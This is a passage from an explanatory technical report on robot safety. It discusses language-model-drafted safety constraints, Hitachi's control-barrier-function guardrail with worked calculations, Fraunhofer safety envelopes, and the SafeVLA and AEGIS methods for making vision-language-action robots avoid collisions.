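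Originally, the robot had to respond to the radiographer's commands in less than a second. But a radiographer can approve a movement before the patient has settled, and a robot that responds this fast will then move too soon. Under the revised requirement, a command takes effect only when the robot has finished its start-up checks, the patient's posture is valid and the patient is ready. The one-second limit applies after that. The team also added a waiting period after every change of posture. They derived these rules for a prototype and have no clinical data on whether the rules prevent injuries.

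### Language models that draft the constraints

Much of this work is reading standards and filling in tables, so researchers are trying to automate it. Hitachi has built an analysis around a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts), and others use large language models.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, use a language model only before operation. Their prompt gives the model the role of a senior safety expert and has it interpret ISO 13849, the standard that defines performance levels. The model returns a maximum speed, a delay, a braking distance and a requirement for fault detection. These values go into a rule, which engineers are supposed to verify:

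d ≥ v·T + 1.5·b

Here d is the current distance between the person and the robot, v is the highest speed at which they can approach each other, T is the delay from camera image to stop signal, and b is the robot's braking distance.

While the robot is working, two identical small computers each process camera images with a neural network that locates people. Fixed code on each computer then compares people's distance from the robot with the limit, and stops or slows the robot if anyone is too close. No language model runs during this time. The computers monitor each other, so that one can keep protecting people while the other restarts.

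Over 10,000 processing cycles, the delay averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds depending on the scene, and the longest was 58 milliseconds. Those cycles take only about six minutes, which is too short to reveal rare delays. The system detected a frozen AI chip in 2 milliseconds and a power drop in 38 milliseconds. It took 2 seconds to report a faulty sensor because the designers set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in that time, so protection depends on the other computer's sensor still working. The person-detection tests measured speed but did not measure how often the network overlooks someone.

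Huang and colleagues also tested detectors for unusual objects and unusual behaviour, running them on a workstation. Given one normal and one abnormal example, the detectors rated the abnormal one as more unusual 68 percent of the time for objects and 75 percent for behaviour. Guessing would give 50 percent. On one set of objects, the figure was only 45 percent.

They did not measure how accurately the language model extracts constraints, and the drafted rule can require much less distance than the separation formula in ISO/TS 15066. For example, a person might walk at 1.6 m/s toward the arm from the separation-distance table, which moves at 1.0 m/s and brakes within 0.15 m. With a delay of 58 milliseconds, the drafted rule requires a distance of 0.38 m, while the ISO formula requires 1.08 m. The drafted rule leaves out the 0.48 m that the person walks while the arm is braking and the 0.30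 m for a reaching hand and position errors. It adds an extra half of the braking distance, which makes up only 0.08 m of the difference. The fixed code would enforce this rule reliably, but the arm could still hit the person.

### How the drafts compare with experts' work

*A Case Study of STPA using ChatGPT* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of ChatGPT with human experts, using an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. ChatGPT was too unreliable to use without human intervention, but when the work was carefully divided between ChatGPT and people, the results could be better than the experts' own. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) tested ChatGPT and Gemini on STPA without human help and found weaknesses in both analyses.

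*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed. It also cites *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), in which only 19 to 37 percent of the scenarios from four leading models were valid. (HAZOP is the older method from which SHARD derives.) By contrast, *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy on individual STPA tasks, tested on analyses that engineers and researchers had already built.

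Most of these tests used models that are now well out of date, and the model makes a large difference. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built an STPA tool and had it analyse itself. With a strong pair of models, the tool rediscovered all eight rules that govern its own logging, version control and similar functions, but with a weaker pair it found only three.

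Their tool also guards against missed cases, a common weakness of generated analyses. Ordinary code creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. Other checks flag vague constraints, such as "the system should be safe", and unverified references to standards. But the model itself draws the control structure, so if it leaves out the person in the armchair, the code won't create the slots that would reveal the omission.

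Better models may not solve the problem that concerns Siddique most. An engineer who reviews a finished draft tends to check what is on the list and spends less time looking for what is missing. Siddique illustrates this with an engineer who would find 85 percent of the hazards alone and a model that finds 65 percent. If reading the draft first, under time pressure, reduces the engineer's ability to find further hazards to a tenth of its normal level, the two together find only 68 percent:

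0.65 + 0.35 × (0.10 × 0.85) ≈ 0.68

If the engineer works first and the model then looks for gaps, the estimate rises to 90 percent. Siddique chose these values for illustration and nobody has measured them in safety work, so the size of the effect is unknown. By the same formula, reviewing a draft does as well as working alone if the engineer keeps about two thirds of their normal ability. An experiment could test whether real reviewers keep that much. Until then, letting the engineer go first loses little beyond the time a draft would have saved.

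For medical devices, *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) proposes treating everything the model writes as a candidate. Each item must link to its source document, and an expert must inspect that source and record a reason for accepting the item. For the distance rule above, the link would lead to ISO 13849, which covers the reliability of control systems and gives no formula for separation distance. That should prompt a reviewer to check the rule against ISO/TS 15066. Source links are less helpful for finding hazards that the draft omits.

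### Hazards that nobody listed

Woodman and colleagues concede that no method is guaranteed to find every hazard of a personal robot. Their example is a user whose clothes are wet from the rain, which none of the systematic methods they examined would have identified. Siddique adds that nobody can verify that an analysis is complete before deployment, because new kinds of failure become visible only through incidents. This is the main objection to relying on a hazard analysis in a home or on a street, and it is valid but limited.

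Overlooking a cause matters less if the hazard list names dangerous states, because there are far fewer states than causes. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten system-level hazards, all worded without a cause. For example, "The robot is closer to an obstacle than its stopping distance" applies whether the obstacle is a child, a dog, a forklift or something the engineers never imagined. A rule based on this state can therefore protect people from causes nobody listed, provided that the sensors detect the obstacle. It doesn't protect against other hazards, such as an electric shock to a user in wet clothes when water drips into the robot.

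The usual reply to the objection is that engineers keep updating the analysis with what they learn from the incidents, near misses and unexpected stops they record during operation. Woodman and colleagues expected their checklist to grow in this way, and their system recorded which policy restricted which motor and when.

Updating works much better for a large fleet than for a single robot. If a hazard appears once in 10,000 hours of operation, a thousand robots that each run four hours a day will meet it every two or three days on average, while a single robot will take almost seven years. Manufacturers would have to share their records to get the full benefit, but Siddique notes that liability concerns usually keep incident databases closed to outsiders. The update also comes too late to protect the first person who meets a new hazard. There seems to be no published measurement of how many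 missed hazards this kind of updating catches, or how quickly.

Some methods reassess the danger while the robot is working. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (2025) combines the distance between the robot and parts of the person's body, the robot's speed and the direction of the person's head into a single hazard score. Because the score depends only on these quantities, it would be the same whether the robot held a sponge or a pair of scissors. Models trained to rate household dangers could take the object into account, but they can also be wrong.

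Until an update arrives, the robot's behaviour in unforeseen situations depends on its default. Woodman and colleagues chose to stop the robot after any error, failure or unanticipated event, and accepted that it would sometimes not finish its task. Stopping is a good default for a robot that sorts parts, but a robot handing someone a cup of hot tea could spill it by stopping with its gripper half open.

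## Correcting unsafe commands instead of stopping the machine

Even when a sudden stop spills nothing, it can disrupt other work. A driverless cart that halts in a factory aisle blocks the carts behind it, and a train that stops between stations holds up the line. On 15 September 2026, the Japanese industrial group Hitachi announced a guardrail for AI-controlled machines in factories, energy and transport. It corrects unsafe commands and stops the machine only when a correction isn't enough. According to Mynavi News, a Japanese news site, the guardrail cut excessive stops by 89 percent in simulation compared with conventional emergency stopping.

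### From plant documents to corrected commands

Hitachi's method begins at the design stage with a system's specifications and structural data, which are enormous for a power plant or a railway. It organises them into a knowledge graph that links devices, their functions and the controls that act on them, then follows these links to analyse hazards. In the graph of a driverless cart, for example, the brake might depend on a controller and the controller on a laser scanner, so the analysis would show that a dirty scanner window could make the brake fail. The method turns findings like this into safety constraints.

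There seems to be no published test of this step, but Hitachi has used a similar graph to diagnose faults in industrial plants. Hitachi (2025) reports in slides that a system with such a graph found 90 percent of the correct causes and countermeasures, while a language model that only searched documents found 67 percent. Diagnosis is easier because the fault has already happened and a repair shows whether the answer was right.

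Each constraint becomes a condition on quantities such as stopping margin, speed, acceleration and distance from obstacles. While the machine runs, the guardrail uses control barrier functions (CBFs) to check the AI's commands against these conditions. It passes commands that meet the conditions and changes the others only as much as needed to meet them. If no correction can meet the conditions, a safety device separate from the AI stops the machine.

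In the Hitachi interview *フィジカルAIを支える技術要素とは？* (2026), Tanaka, who heads the company's robotics research department, favours letting the model reason freely and setting limits at execution, because strict rules from the start could keep an AI from finding solutions that no engineer would think of. This design is simple and makes safety easier to ensure, but Tanaka concedes that the limits may still block a groundbreaking answer. The check at execution must also be quick, because controllers on the machine have to react within milliseconds.

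### The barrier condition

A control barrier function, usually written h, assigns a number to every state of the machine. The number is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. For a robot driving toward a fixed obstacle, a natural choice is the distance that would be left over after a full stop:

h = d − d_min − v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min the minimum gap the robot must keep, v its speed and a its maximum braking deceleration. This is the warehouse robot's stopping-distance formula, rearranged and without the delay. If h is 0.10 m, the robot could brake fully now and stop 10 cm before reaching the minimum gap.

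To keep h from becoming negative, the guardrail has to limit how fast it falls. The distance shrinks at the rate v. The speed changes at the rate u, which is the commanded acceleration and is negative for braking. The rate of change of h is therefore

ḣ = −v − v·u/a

With full braking, u equals −a and the two terms cancel. The robot approaches the obstacle exactly as fast as its stopping distance shrinks, so h stays constant. At a steady speed, u is zero and h falls at the rate v. If the robot accelerates, h falls faster.

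The barrier condition ties the permitted rate of fall to the margin that is left:

ḣ ≥ −γ·h

The engineer chooses the gain γ, which has units of "per second". When the margin h is large, the robot may approach quickly. As h shrinks, so does the permitted rate, and at h = 0 the margin may not fall any further. Under this condition, the margin can't fall faster than an exponential curve. With a gain of 1 per second and a starting margin of 15 cm, at least 5.5 cm is left after one second and 2.0 cm after two, and the margin never drops below zero.

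Inserting the rate of change into the condition and solving for the command gives

u ≤ −a·(1 − γ·h/v)

As long as h isn't negative, the braking this requires never exceeds a, so the robot's brakes can always deliver it. This is why h includes the braking distance. The simpler barrier d − d_min changes at the rate −v, which doesn't contain u, so it puts no limit on an acceleration command. If it were used to limit speed instead, with a gain of 1, a robot 1.0 m from an obstacle with a minimum gap of 0.4 m could drive no faster than 0.6 m/s. No brake could slow a robot already moving at 1.2 m/s to that speed instantly.

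### Choosing the nearest safe command

The condition usually permits many commands. A safety filter picks the one closest to the AI's own, which engineers write as an optimisation problem:

minimise (u − u_AI)² subject to u ≤ −a·(1 − γ·h/v) and −a ≤ u ≤ u_max

Here u_AI is the AI's command and u_max is the strongest acceleration the motors can produce. A machine with several motors has a list of commands instead of one number, and every safety constraint adds a barrier condition. For most robots these conditions are linear in the commands. The problem is then a quadratic program, which a small computer can solve in every control cycle.

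Suppose the robot is driving at 1.2 m/s, 1.0 m from an obstacle. The minimum gap is 0.4 m, the brakes can deliver 1.6 m/s², and there is no delay. The braking distance is 1.2²/3.2 = 0.45 m, so

h = 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.45 = 0.15 m

With a gain of 1 per second, the command must satisfy

u ≤ −1.6 × (1 − 0.15/1.2) = −1.4 m/s²

The robot has to brake at at least 1.4 m/s². If the AI commands an acceleration of 0.5 m/s², the filter replaces it with braking at exactly 1.4 m/s². If the AI commands braking at 1.5 m/s², the filter changes nothing.

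The filter repeats this calculation as the robot moves. If the AI keeps commanding more speed, the robot slows to about 6 cm/s after one second, when it is 46 cm from the obstacle, and continues slowly toward the minimum gap. An emergency stop at full braking would have stopped it in 0.75 seconds, 55 cm from the obstacle. The two outcomes are similar here because the robot was already close to the edge of the safe set when the filter began correcting the commands. Most of the filter's benefit comes earlier in the approach, and the gain determines how much earlier. The table shows the limits on a robot moving at 1.2 m/s.

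| Distance to the obstacle | h | Gain of 1 per second | Gain of 5 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 m | 2.15 m | May accelerate by up to 1.27 m/s² | No practical limit |
| 2.05 m | 1.20 m | May hold its speed | No practical limit |
| 1.50 m | 0.65 m | Must brake at 0.73 m/s² or more | May accelerate by up to 2.7 m/s² |
| 1.00 m | 0.15 m | Must brake at 1.4 m/s² or more | Must brake at 0.6 m/s² or more |
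| 0.85 m | 0 | Must brake at 1.6 m/s² | Must brake at 1.6 m/s² |

A low gain makes the robot slow down early and gently, even for obstacles it would never have come near, while a high gain leaves the AI's commands unchanged for longer but relies on hard braking at the last moment, when there is the least room for error.

Correction preserves more of the AI's command when the robot can also move sideways. Suppose a robot is 0.7 m from a shelf and must stay at least 0.4 m away. The simple barrier d − d_min is good enough here because the robot is slow and its wheels follow speed commands almost instantly. With a gain of 1, the robot may approach the shelf at no more than 0.3 m/s. If the AI commands 0.8 m/s toward the shelf and 0.6 m/s along it, the nearest safe command lowers the speed toward the shelf to 0.3 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged. The robot keeps moving along the shelf,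 whereas an emergency stop would have set both speeds to zero.

A filter that corrects unsafe commands can't plan a detour. When the AI drives the robot straight at an obstacle, the nearest safe command is a slower version of the same movement, so the robot creeps toward the obstacle until the AI or a person changes the plan.

### A distance error of 20 centimetres

All of this arithmetic depends on the measured distance. If the scanner reports 1.0 m and the obstacle is really 0.8 m away, the true margin is

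h = 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05 m

The robot is outside the safe set, and even full braking would leave a gap of only 0.35 m. It would still avoid a collision because the minimum gap includes some reserve. But the filter calculates a margin of 0.15 m and so requires less than full braking. If the error stays constant and the AI keeps commanding forward motion, the robot slowly approaches to within 0.2 m of the obstacle. The calculated h stays positive throughout, so the filter would not raise an alarm. With a constant error of more than 0.4 m, the robot would touch the obstacle.

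If the scanner is known to be wrong by up to 0.2 m, a designer can subtract that amount from its reading before calculating h, as Or's check does with its distance estimates. The filter would then require full braking from 1.05 m away, 0.2 m earlier than before. Hitachi's *Fundamental Technology* (2026) describes an architecture for AI in critical operations that rejects input data if they fail an authenticity check and uses diverse redundant systems to make decisions more reliable. An authenticity check can catch forged data but not a genuine reading that is 0.2 m off. To catch that error, the robot needs a second sensor of a different kind.

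### What the 89 percent covers

The 89 percent figure comes from a simulated automated driving system in an environment shared by people and automatic machines. Mynavi News reports that the comparison was with conventional emergency-stop control, but it doesn't give the number of stops or define an excessive one. Figures also seem not to have been published for missed hazards, how the simulated people behaved, or how often the separate safety device had to intervene.

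The most important omission is the rate of missed hazards, because a looser safety limit would also have cut needless stops. A well-built barrier filter can cut them without loosening the limit, by slowing the robot early enough to keep the full required distance. The result is therefore plausible, but without that rate nobody outside Hitachi can tell how much of the 89 percent reduction comes from better control and how much, if any, from a looser limit.

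A controller that can only drive normally or stop is a weak baseline for judging barrier functions. The factory cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied slow the robot in a warning field before stopping it, without barrier functions or AI. Such a cell would also produce fewer stops than an emergency-stop system, so part of the improvement may come from slowing down. A comparison with graded slowdown would show what the barrier functions add.

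A robot that crawls toward an obstacle at 6 cm/s hasn't stopped, but it isn't doing much work. If the simulation counted only full stops as lost time, the gain in working time could be well below 89 percent.

### What a needless stop costs

The value of avoiding a stop depends on what happens after it. Suppose a cart travelling at 1.2 m/s brakes at 1.6 m/s² for an obstacle that turns out to be harmless, then accelerates back to full speed at 0.5 m/s². Braking and accelerating take 3.15 seconds over a distance the cart would have covered in about 1.6 seconds at full speed, so it loses about 1.6 seconds plus the time it stands still. If a person has to walk over and reset the safety system, the cart might lose two minutes.

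In the earlier example, a guardrail that wrongly refused 1 percent of safe movements caused about 100 needless stops per shift. With manual resets, these stops take up 3 hours and 20 minutes, so an 89 percent cut would save about three hours. The same cut would save almost nothing with automatic restarts and no waiting, because the stops would then total less than three minutes. A factory that already restarts its carts automatically would therefore gain little from correcting commands, unless each stop also holds up other machines, as it usually does in a dense fleet or on a single railway track.

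Published measurements of how much efficiency is lost to safety stops are hard to find. *Symbiotic Safety*, a Hitachi paper by Ishigooka, Yamada and colleagues, states that emergency stops lower the risk of collisions but may reduce efficiency. Part of the loss arises in task planning, before any guardrail acts. *Learning and planning for optimal synergistic human-robot coordination in manufacturing contexts* (2025) points out that a task planner with no information about safety rules sends people and robots into each other's way, which triggers more safety stops. Giving the robot a job at the opposite end of the bench from a person can prevent stops that a filter could only make less disruptive.

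### An envelope around a learned arm controller

Hitachi had already tested safeguards for a learned controller with Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute for cognitive systems. The project ran from August 2024 to March 2025, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026). The controller moved a simulated robot arm that had to carry a cube to a target without hitting a worker, who entered the workspace in different ways. It had been trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that does not guarantee safe movements.

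The team went through a list of generic AI component failures, assessed how each would affect the arm, and chose a countermeasure for each remaining risk. Fraunhofer IKS calls the combined countermeasures an AI safety envelope. Its *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* divides them into self-protecting, self-monitoring and self-checking measures. These surround the learned controller so that the whole system is dependable even though the controller isn't.

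Across 10,000 simulated scenarios, the team measured how often the arm finished safely and how often it completed its task. Each measure improved the safety rate, and combining them all improved it more than any single one did, which suggests that they caught different problems. *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration* (Kreutz, Beck and colleagues, 2026) also concludes from simulation that measures chosen in this way are effective. One of the paper's four authors works at Hitachi.

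The envelope also intervened in some scenarios that the controller would have completed safely. Fraunhofer IKS considers such caution generally desirable and calls the lost productivity acceptable, without giving a figure. Hitachi, in its later guardrail, treats the same kind of intervention as a problem to solve. The two views fit different machines, because an arm that drops out of one cycle loses a few seconds, while a stopped train can delay every train behind it.

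### Switching safety functions as pedestrians' behaviour changes

Another way to avoid needless stops is to change the assumptions behind the safety limits. Hitachi's *Development of system control technology for achieving a high degree of safety* (2021) introduced this idea for warehouses and factories as "symbiotic safety". People and machines follow shared rules, and the machines can work faster because the rules make people's movements easier to predict.

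Hitachi developed this further with Fraunhofer IESE, a software engineering institute, and applied it to self-driving shuttles at pedestrian crossings. A cautious designer has to assume that any pedestrian might suddenly run into the road, in the worst case at a speed Fraunhofer IESE compares to that of an Olympic champion. Suppose a shuttle drives at 5 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², so it needs 2.5 seconds to stop. In that time a sprinter at 10 m/s covers 25 m, and someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 4 m. Under the worst-case assumption, the shuttle has to brake for anyone within 25 m of its path, which on a busy street means at almost every crossing.

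The joint system assumes the worst case until the situation justifies a more realistic assumption. A method called situation-aware dynamic risk assessment estimates how pedestrians are likely to behave, as a human driver would. In related work, a team at Fraunhofer IESE calculates such risks with a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Another component checks whether the vehicle's abilities are still good enough for the less cautious assumption. If fog shortened the range of its cameras, for example, the vehicle would have to adapt.

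Hitachi (2024) describes a test in which a self-driving vehicle repeatedly approached a crossing. When pedestrians often ran out in front of it, the safety function stopped the vehicle. As more of them walked at a normal pace and followed the rules, the vehicle switched to a different safety function and stopped less often. A driver and an assistant stayed on board throughout. Fraunhofer IESE adds that the team evaluated the system in simulation and at a closed site on a Hitachi campus, and that the vehicle no longer had to wait every time it met a pedestrian. Neither account reports how many crossings, stops or close calls there were.

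The weak point is predicting the next pedestrian's behavior from that of earlier ones. If 300 people in a row have crossed without running, we can be 95 percent confident only that no more than about 1 in 100 people run. At a crossing with 1,000 pedestrians a day, up to ten might still run. This estimate also assumes that the next pedestrians resemble the earlier ones, which stops being true when school lets out. A relaxed setting is therefore much easier to defend if the vehicle also reacts to the individual in front of it, for instance by returning to worst-case assumptions as soon as it detects a child or someone speeding up.

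### When the barrier guarantee fails

A barrier function guarantees safety only for the machine its equations describe. The next table shows what happens when one fact at a time changes for the robot in the worked example, which has a calculated margin of 0.15 m.

| What is different in reality | True margin h |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 m |
| The obstacle is 0.2 m closer than measured | −0.05 m |
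| The brakes deliver 1.0 m/s² because the load is heavy | −0.12 m |
| The robot starts braking 0.25 s late | −0.15 m |
| The obstacle is a person walking toward the robot at 1 m/s | −0.60 m |

The heavy load makes the filter's model wrong. The filter's calculation uses a braking limit of 1.6 m/s², which the robot can no longer reach. Worn brakes or a wet floor have the same effect. A guardrail can partly correct for this by comparing the deceleration it commands with the deceleration it measures and lowering the limit when the measured value falls short, but it can detect a wet floor only once the robot has started to brake.

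Late sensing uses up 0.30 m here, as it did in the warehouse aisle. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in every control cycle. The mathematics assumes that the filter adjusts its command continuously, but a real controller holds each command until the next cycle. At ten cycles per second, the robot travels 12 cm between corrections.

The walking person is the worst case in the table. If the filter were given the person's speed but kept the same h, it would require braking at 2.7 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver. No permitted command would satisfy the condition, so the optimisation would have no solution. Even with full braking, the robot and the person would collide after about 0.6 seconds, with the robot still moving at 0.28 m/s, unless the person stopped or stepped aside. To act early enough, the filter would have needed an h that included the distance a person can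 walk while the robot brakes.

Designers can build all of these reserves into h, but the robot then slows down much more often. Without them, full braking begins 0.85 m from the obstacle. Allowing for the distance error and the delay increases that distance to 1.35 m, and also allowing for a person who approaches at 1 m/s increases it to 2.35 m. In a narrow aisle, a robot with all the reserves might never reach full speed, which brings back some of the lost time that correcting commands was supposed to prevent.

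Constraints can also conflict. Suppose the robot carries a stack of boxes that starts to slide when it brakes harder than 1.0 m/s². If the robot must brake at 1.4 m/s² or more to avoid an obstacle, no command satisfies both constraints. The usual remedy is to rank the constraints and let the optimiser break the less important one by the smallest possible amount, so the robot brakes at 1.4 m/s² and the boxes may slide. Finding the conflict during design is better. If the engineer sets the braking limit to 1.0 m/s² whenever the robot carries boxes, h reaches zero at 1.12 m instead of 0.85 m, and the robot can stop gently in time. Hitachi's knowledge graph might help here, since it could link the load, the brakes and the obstacle rule before the machine runs.

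When the optimisation has no solution, only the separate stopping device is left. It needs its own distance measurement, or it will share the filter's 20 cm error. Its trigger distance also has to depend on the robot's speed. If the device reacts in 0.1 seconds, a robot moving at 1.2 m/s needs 0.97 m to stop outside the minimum gap. However, a filter with a gain of 1 will have slowed the robot to about 0.7 m/s by that distance, and the robot will then need only 0.62 m. A device set to trigger at a fixed 0.97 m would therefore stop a robot that the filter had already brought under control.

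## Training safety into a robot model or filtering its actions

The barrier filter in the worked examples received the distance to an obstacle as a number. A VLA that clears a kitchen table receives only camera images and an instruction, and its training usually includes no penalty for hitting things. Engineers can retrain the model to propose fewer dangerous movements, or they can leave it unchanged and correct its commands before they reach the motors.

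Even policies that nearly always complete their tasks can act unsafely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu et al., 2026) scored simulated runs of 24 policies against fixed limits. A run counted as unsafe if, for example, a contact exceeded 200 N, the arm pushed an unrelated object more than 5 mm, or a carried object tilted more than 15 degrees. Fifteen policies completed over 90 percent of their tabletop tasks, yet 18 to 28 percent of their runs were unsafe. In harder kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 percent of the successful runs broke at least one limit.

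Some of these violations would do no harm, since 5 mm is a strict limit. In one kitchen task, every successful run of every policy broke a limit, so the task or the limit may be at fault. But in a small test on a real robot arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were also unsafe.

### SafeVLA: a penalty that adjusts itself

SafeVLA, developed at Peking University, retrains the model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, use constrained reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the model a reward for progress on the task. The constrained version also gives it a cost for each unsafe event. Training looks for the policy π that earns the most reward while its cost stays within a limit b:

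maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b

J_R is the expected total reward of a run, and J_C is its expected total cost.

A simpler method would subtract a fixed penalty for every violation, but the right penalty is hard to guess. If it is too small, the robot keeps hitting things, and if it is too large, the robot may learn to do very little. SafeVLA instead multiplies the cost by a number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and updates it after each round of training:

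λ_new = λ_old + α·(J_C − b), but never below zero

The step size α determines how quickly λ changes. While the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and violations weigh more heavily in the next round. Once the cost is below the limit, λ falls and the task counts for more again.

When finding an object, a model trained only for success had an average cost of 11.6. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20 percent of that, or 2.3. With their step size of 0.035, an average cost of 11.6 raises λ by about 0.32 per round, while an average cost of 1.85 lowers it by only 0.016, so the penalty builds up much faster than it fades.

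The multiplier λ determines which actions the model learns to repeat. If an action brings one unit more reward and one unit more cost than usual, its score is (1 − λ)/(1 + λ). Training makes the action more likely at λ = 0.5, where the score is 0.33, and less likely at λ = 2, where it is −0.33.

Five kinds of event add to the cost:

- getting stuck or repeatedly colliding in a tight corner
- hitting an object that was in view a moment earlier
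- damaging or displacing fragile things near the target
- making a precariously placed object fall, such as a knife at the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove

Each violation has a cost of 1, so displacing a vase counts as much as touching the stove. Zhang and colleagues chose equal costs for clarity and note that real use would need weights for severity. They set their limit relative to the record of an unsafe model, which is common practice in this field, and did not base it on what a household would tolerate.

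### What the safety training changed

The experiments took place in simulated homes, where a mobile robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. Training started from SPOC, a model trained by imitation. The main baseline, FLaRe, uses reinforcement learning that rewards only task success, and a variant adds a fixed penalty for violations. Each cell shows the success rate and the average cost per run.

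| Method | Find an object | Pick it up | Find and fetch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, imitation only | 43.0%, cost 13.5 | 86.0%, cost 10.3 | 14.0%, cost 14.0 |
| FLaRe, success only | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
| FLaRe with a fixed penalty | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

Across the three tasks combined, SafeVLA committed 84 percent fewer safety violations than FLaRe. Its success rate was also about three percentage points higher on average, so safety training didn't make the robot worse at its tasks. But the robot still commits eight violations per run when fetching an object, or nine according to another table in the same paper.

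The limit also applies only to the average cost across runs, so an average of 2 could come from 99 runs with no violations and one with 200. Zhang and colleagues checked individual runs and found none with a cost above 10 after safety training. That result very likely doesn't cover the fetching task, where the average cost is at least 8.

How cautiously the model acts depends on the hazards in its training. Training it in single rooms without the five kinds of hazard raised the cost of finding an object from 1.9 to 5.0 and reduced success to 64.5 percent. Changing the colours in the test scenes raised the cost of fetching from 9.0 to 15.3.

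Some of what SafeVLA learned did carry over. In scenes where the task was practically impossible, its average safety cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe, which kept colliding. The team also counted five kinds of violation that were not used in training, such as hitting walls. SafeVLA committed about 0.5 of these per run and FLaRe at least 8. This second result is weaker than it looks, because over 95 percent of these violations also fell under the five kinds used in training.

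SafeVLA also ran on a real two-armed robot in a pick-up task. A separate program first converted the camera images into object positions, which are an easier input for the policy than raw images. Zhang and colleagues report that the robot avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, and they show videos, but they don't give the number of attempts or collisions.

### AEGIS: from a camera image to an obstacle shape

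A filter has to act before contact, so it needs to measure the robot's distance from obstacles. In the tabletop runs that Fan and colleagues scored, excessive force typically lasted a single control step, so a filter that responded only once the force rose would be too late.

AEGIS, developed mainly at Tsinghua University, does this with cameras and leaves the VLA unchanged. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a constraint layer added between an existing model and the robot. VLSA stands for "vision-language-safe action", the paper's name for the general approach.

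Suppose a robot is told to put a bowl on a plate, and a red milk carton is in the way. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, receives the instruction and a camera image and identifies the one object most likely to obstruct the arm. Without the instruction, it might pick the bowl, and the filter would then keep the gripper from reaching it. An object detector then searches the image for the model's output, "red milk carton", and draws a box around the best match.

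The program uses depth measurements from two cameras to represent the contents of the box as a cloud of points in space. It discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, which removes stray readings but can also cut off part of the object, such as a handle. It then encloses the remaining points in the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that contains them all. A second ellipsoid of fixed size encloses the gripper.

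The barrier function h is the gap between the two ellipsoids. For every action, the filter finds the command closest to the VLA's that satisfies the barrier condition. The filter's gain is 10 per second, so a gripper heading straight for the carton at 0.2 m/s keeps its full speed until the gap is 2 cm. The filter therefore leaves most of the VLA's movements unchanged, but if the carton's measured position is off by 2 cm, the gripper can reach the carton before the filter starts to slow the movement.

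Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't touch the obstacle, but the proof applies only if the program has identified the right object and both ellipsoids completely enclose what they represent.

### Fewer collisions, but more failures in long tasks

To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to 16 tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. Each task has one scenario with obstacles near the target and another with obstacles directly in the arm's path. The benchmark runs each of the 32 scenarios 50 times, for a total of 1,600 runs. The base model was π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. In one version of the test, the gripper could move but not turn, and in the other it could do both.

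| Measure | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper can't turn: runs without a collision | 18.7% | 77.9% |
| Gripper can't turn: tasks completed | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Gripper can turn: runs without a collision | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Gripper can turn: tasks completed | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Gripper can turn, long tasks only: runs without a collision | 16.5% | 59.8% |
| Gripper can turn, long tasks only: tasks completed | 54.3% | 46.3% |

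On average, the filter helped the robot finish its tasks, because an arm that knocks over an object often blocks its own path to the target. The second baseline, OpenVLA-OFT, completed only about a quarter of its tasks in either version.

However, in long tasks with a turning gripper, the filter lowered the robot's success rate by eight percentage points. Hu and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, in which the filter can push the arm into positions that are rare in the VLA's training data, such as unusual heights, and the model may then behave erratically.

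Despite the proof, between 22 and 31 percent of the runs included a collision. The main causes were a wrongly chosen obstacle, a wrong position, and an ellipsoid that was too small. The filter also protects only the gripper, so the robot's elbow can hit things.

The filter adds 0.356 milliseconds per step, less than 2 percent of the control cycle. A large vision-language model can't answer a question that quickly, so the figure must cover only the filtering done after the obstacle has been chosen. The distinction matters when a person moves the carton or reaches into the scene during the task. Hu and colleagues leave fast-moving obstacles to future work.

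AEGIS was also tested on a real Franka arm in two tasks, each with two obstacle arrangements. The policy hit the obstacles without AEGIS and avoided them with it, but the evidence is again a video, with no count of how often each happened.

### Training and filtering on the same tasks

The main results for SafeVLA and AEGIS can't be compared directly, because SafeVLA's is a reduction in violations in simulated homes and AEGIS's is the share of collision-free runs at a table. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) tested SafeVLA and VisionCBF, a barrier filter that also works from camera images, in the same five simulated settings. It counted a run as successful only if the robot reached its goal without any violations.

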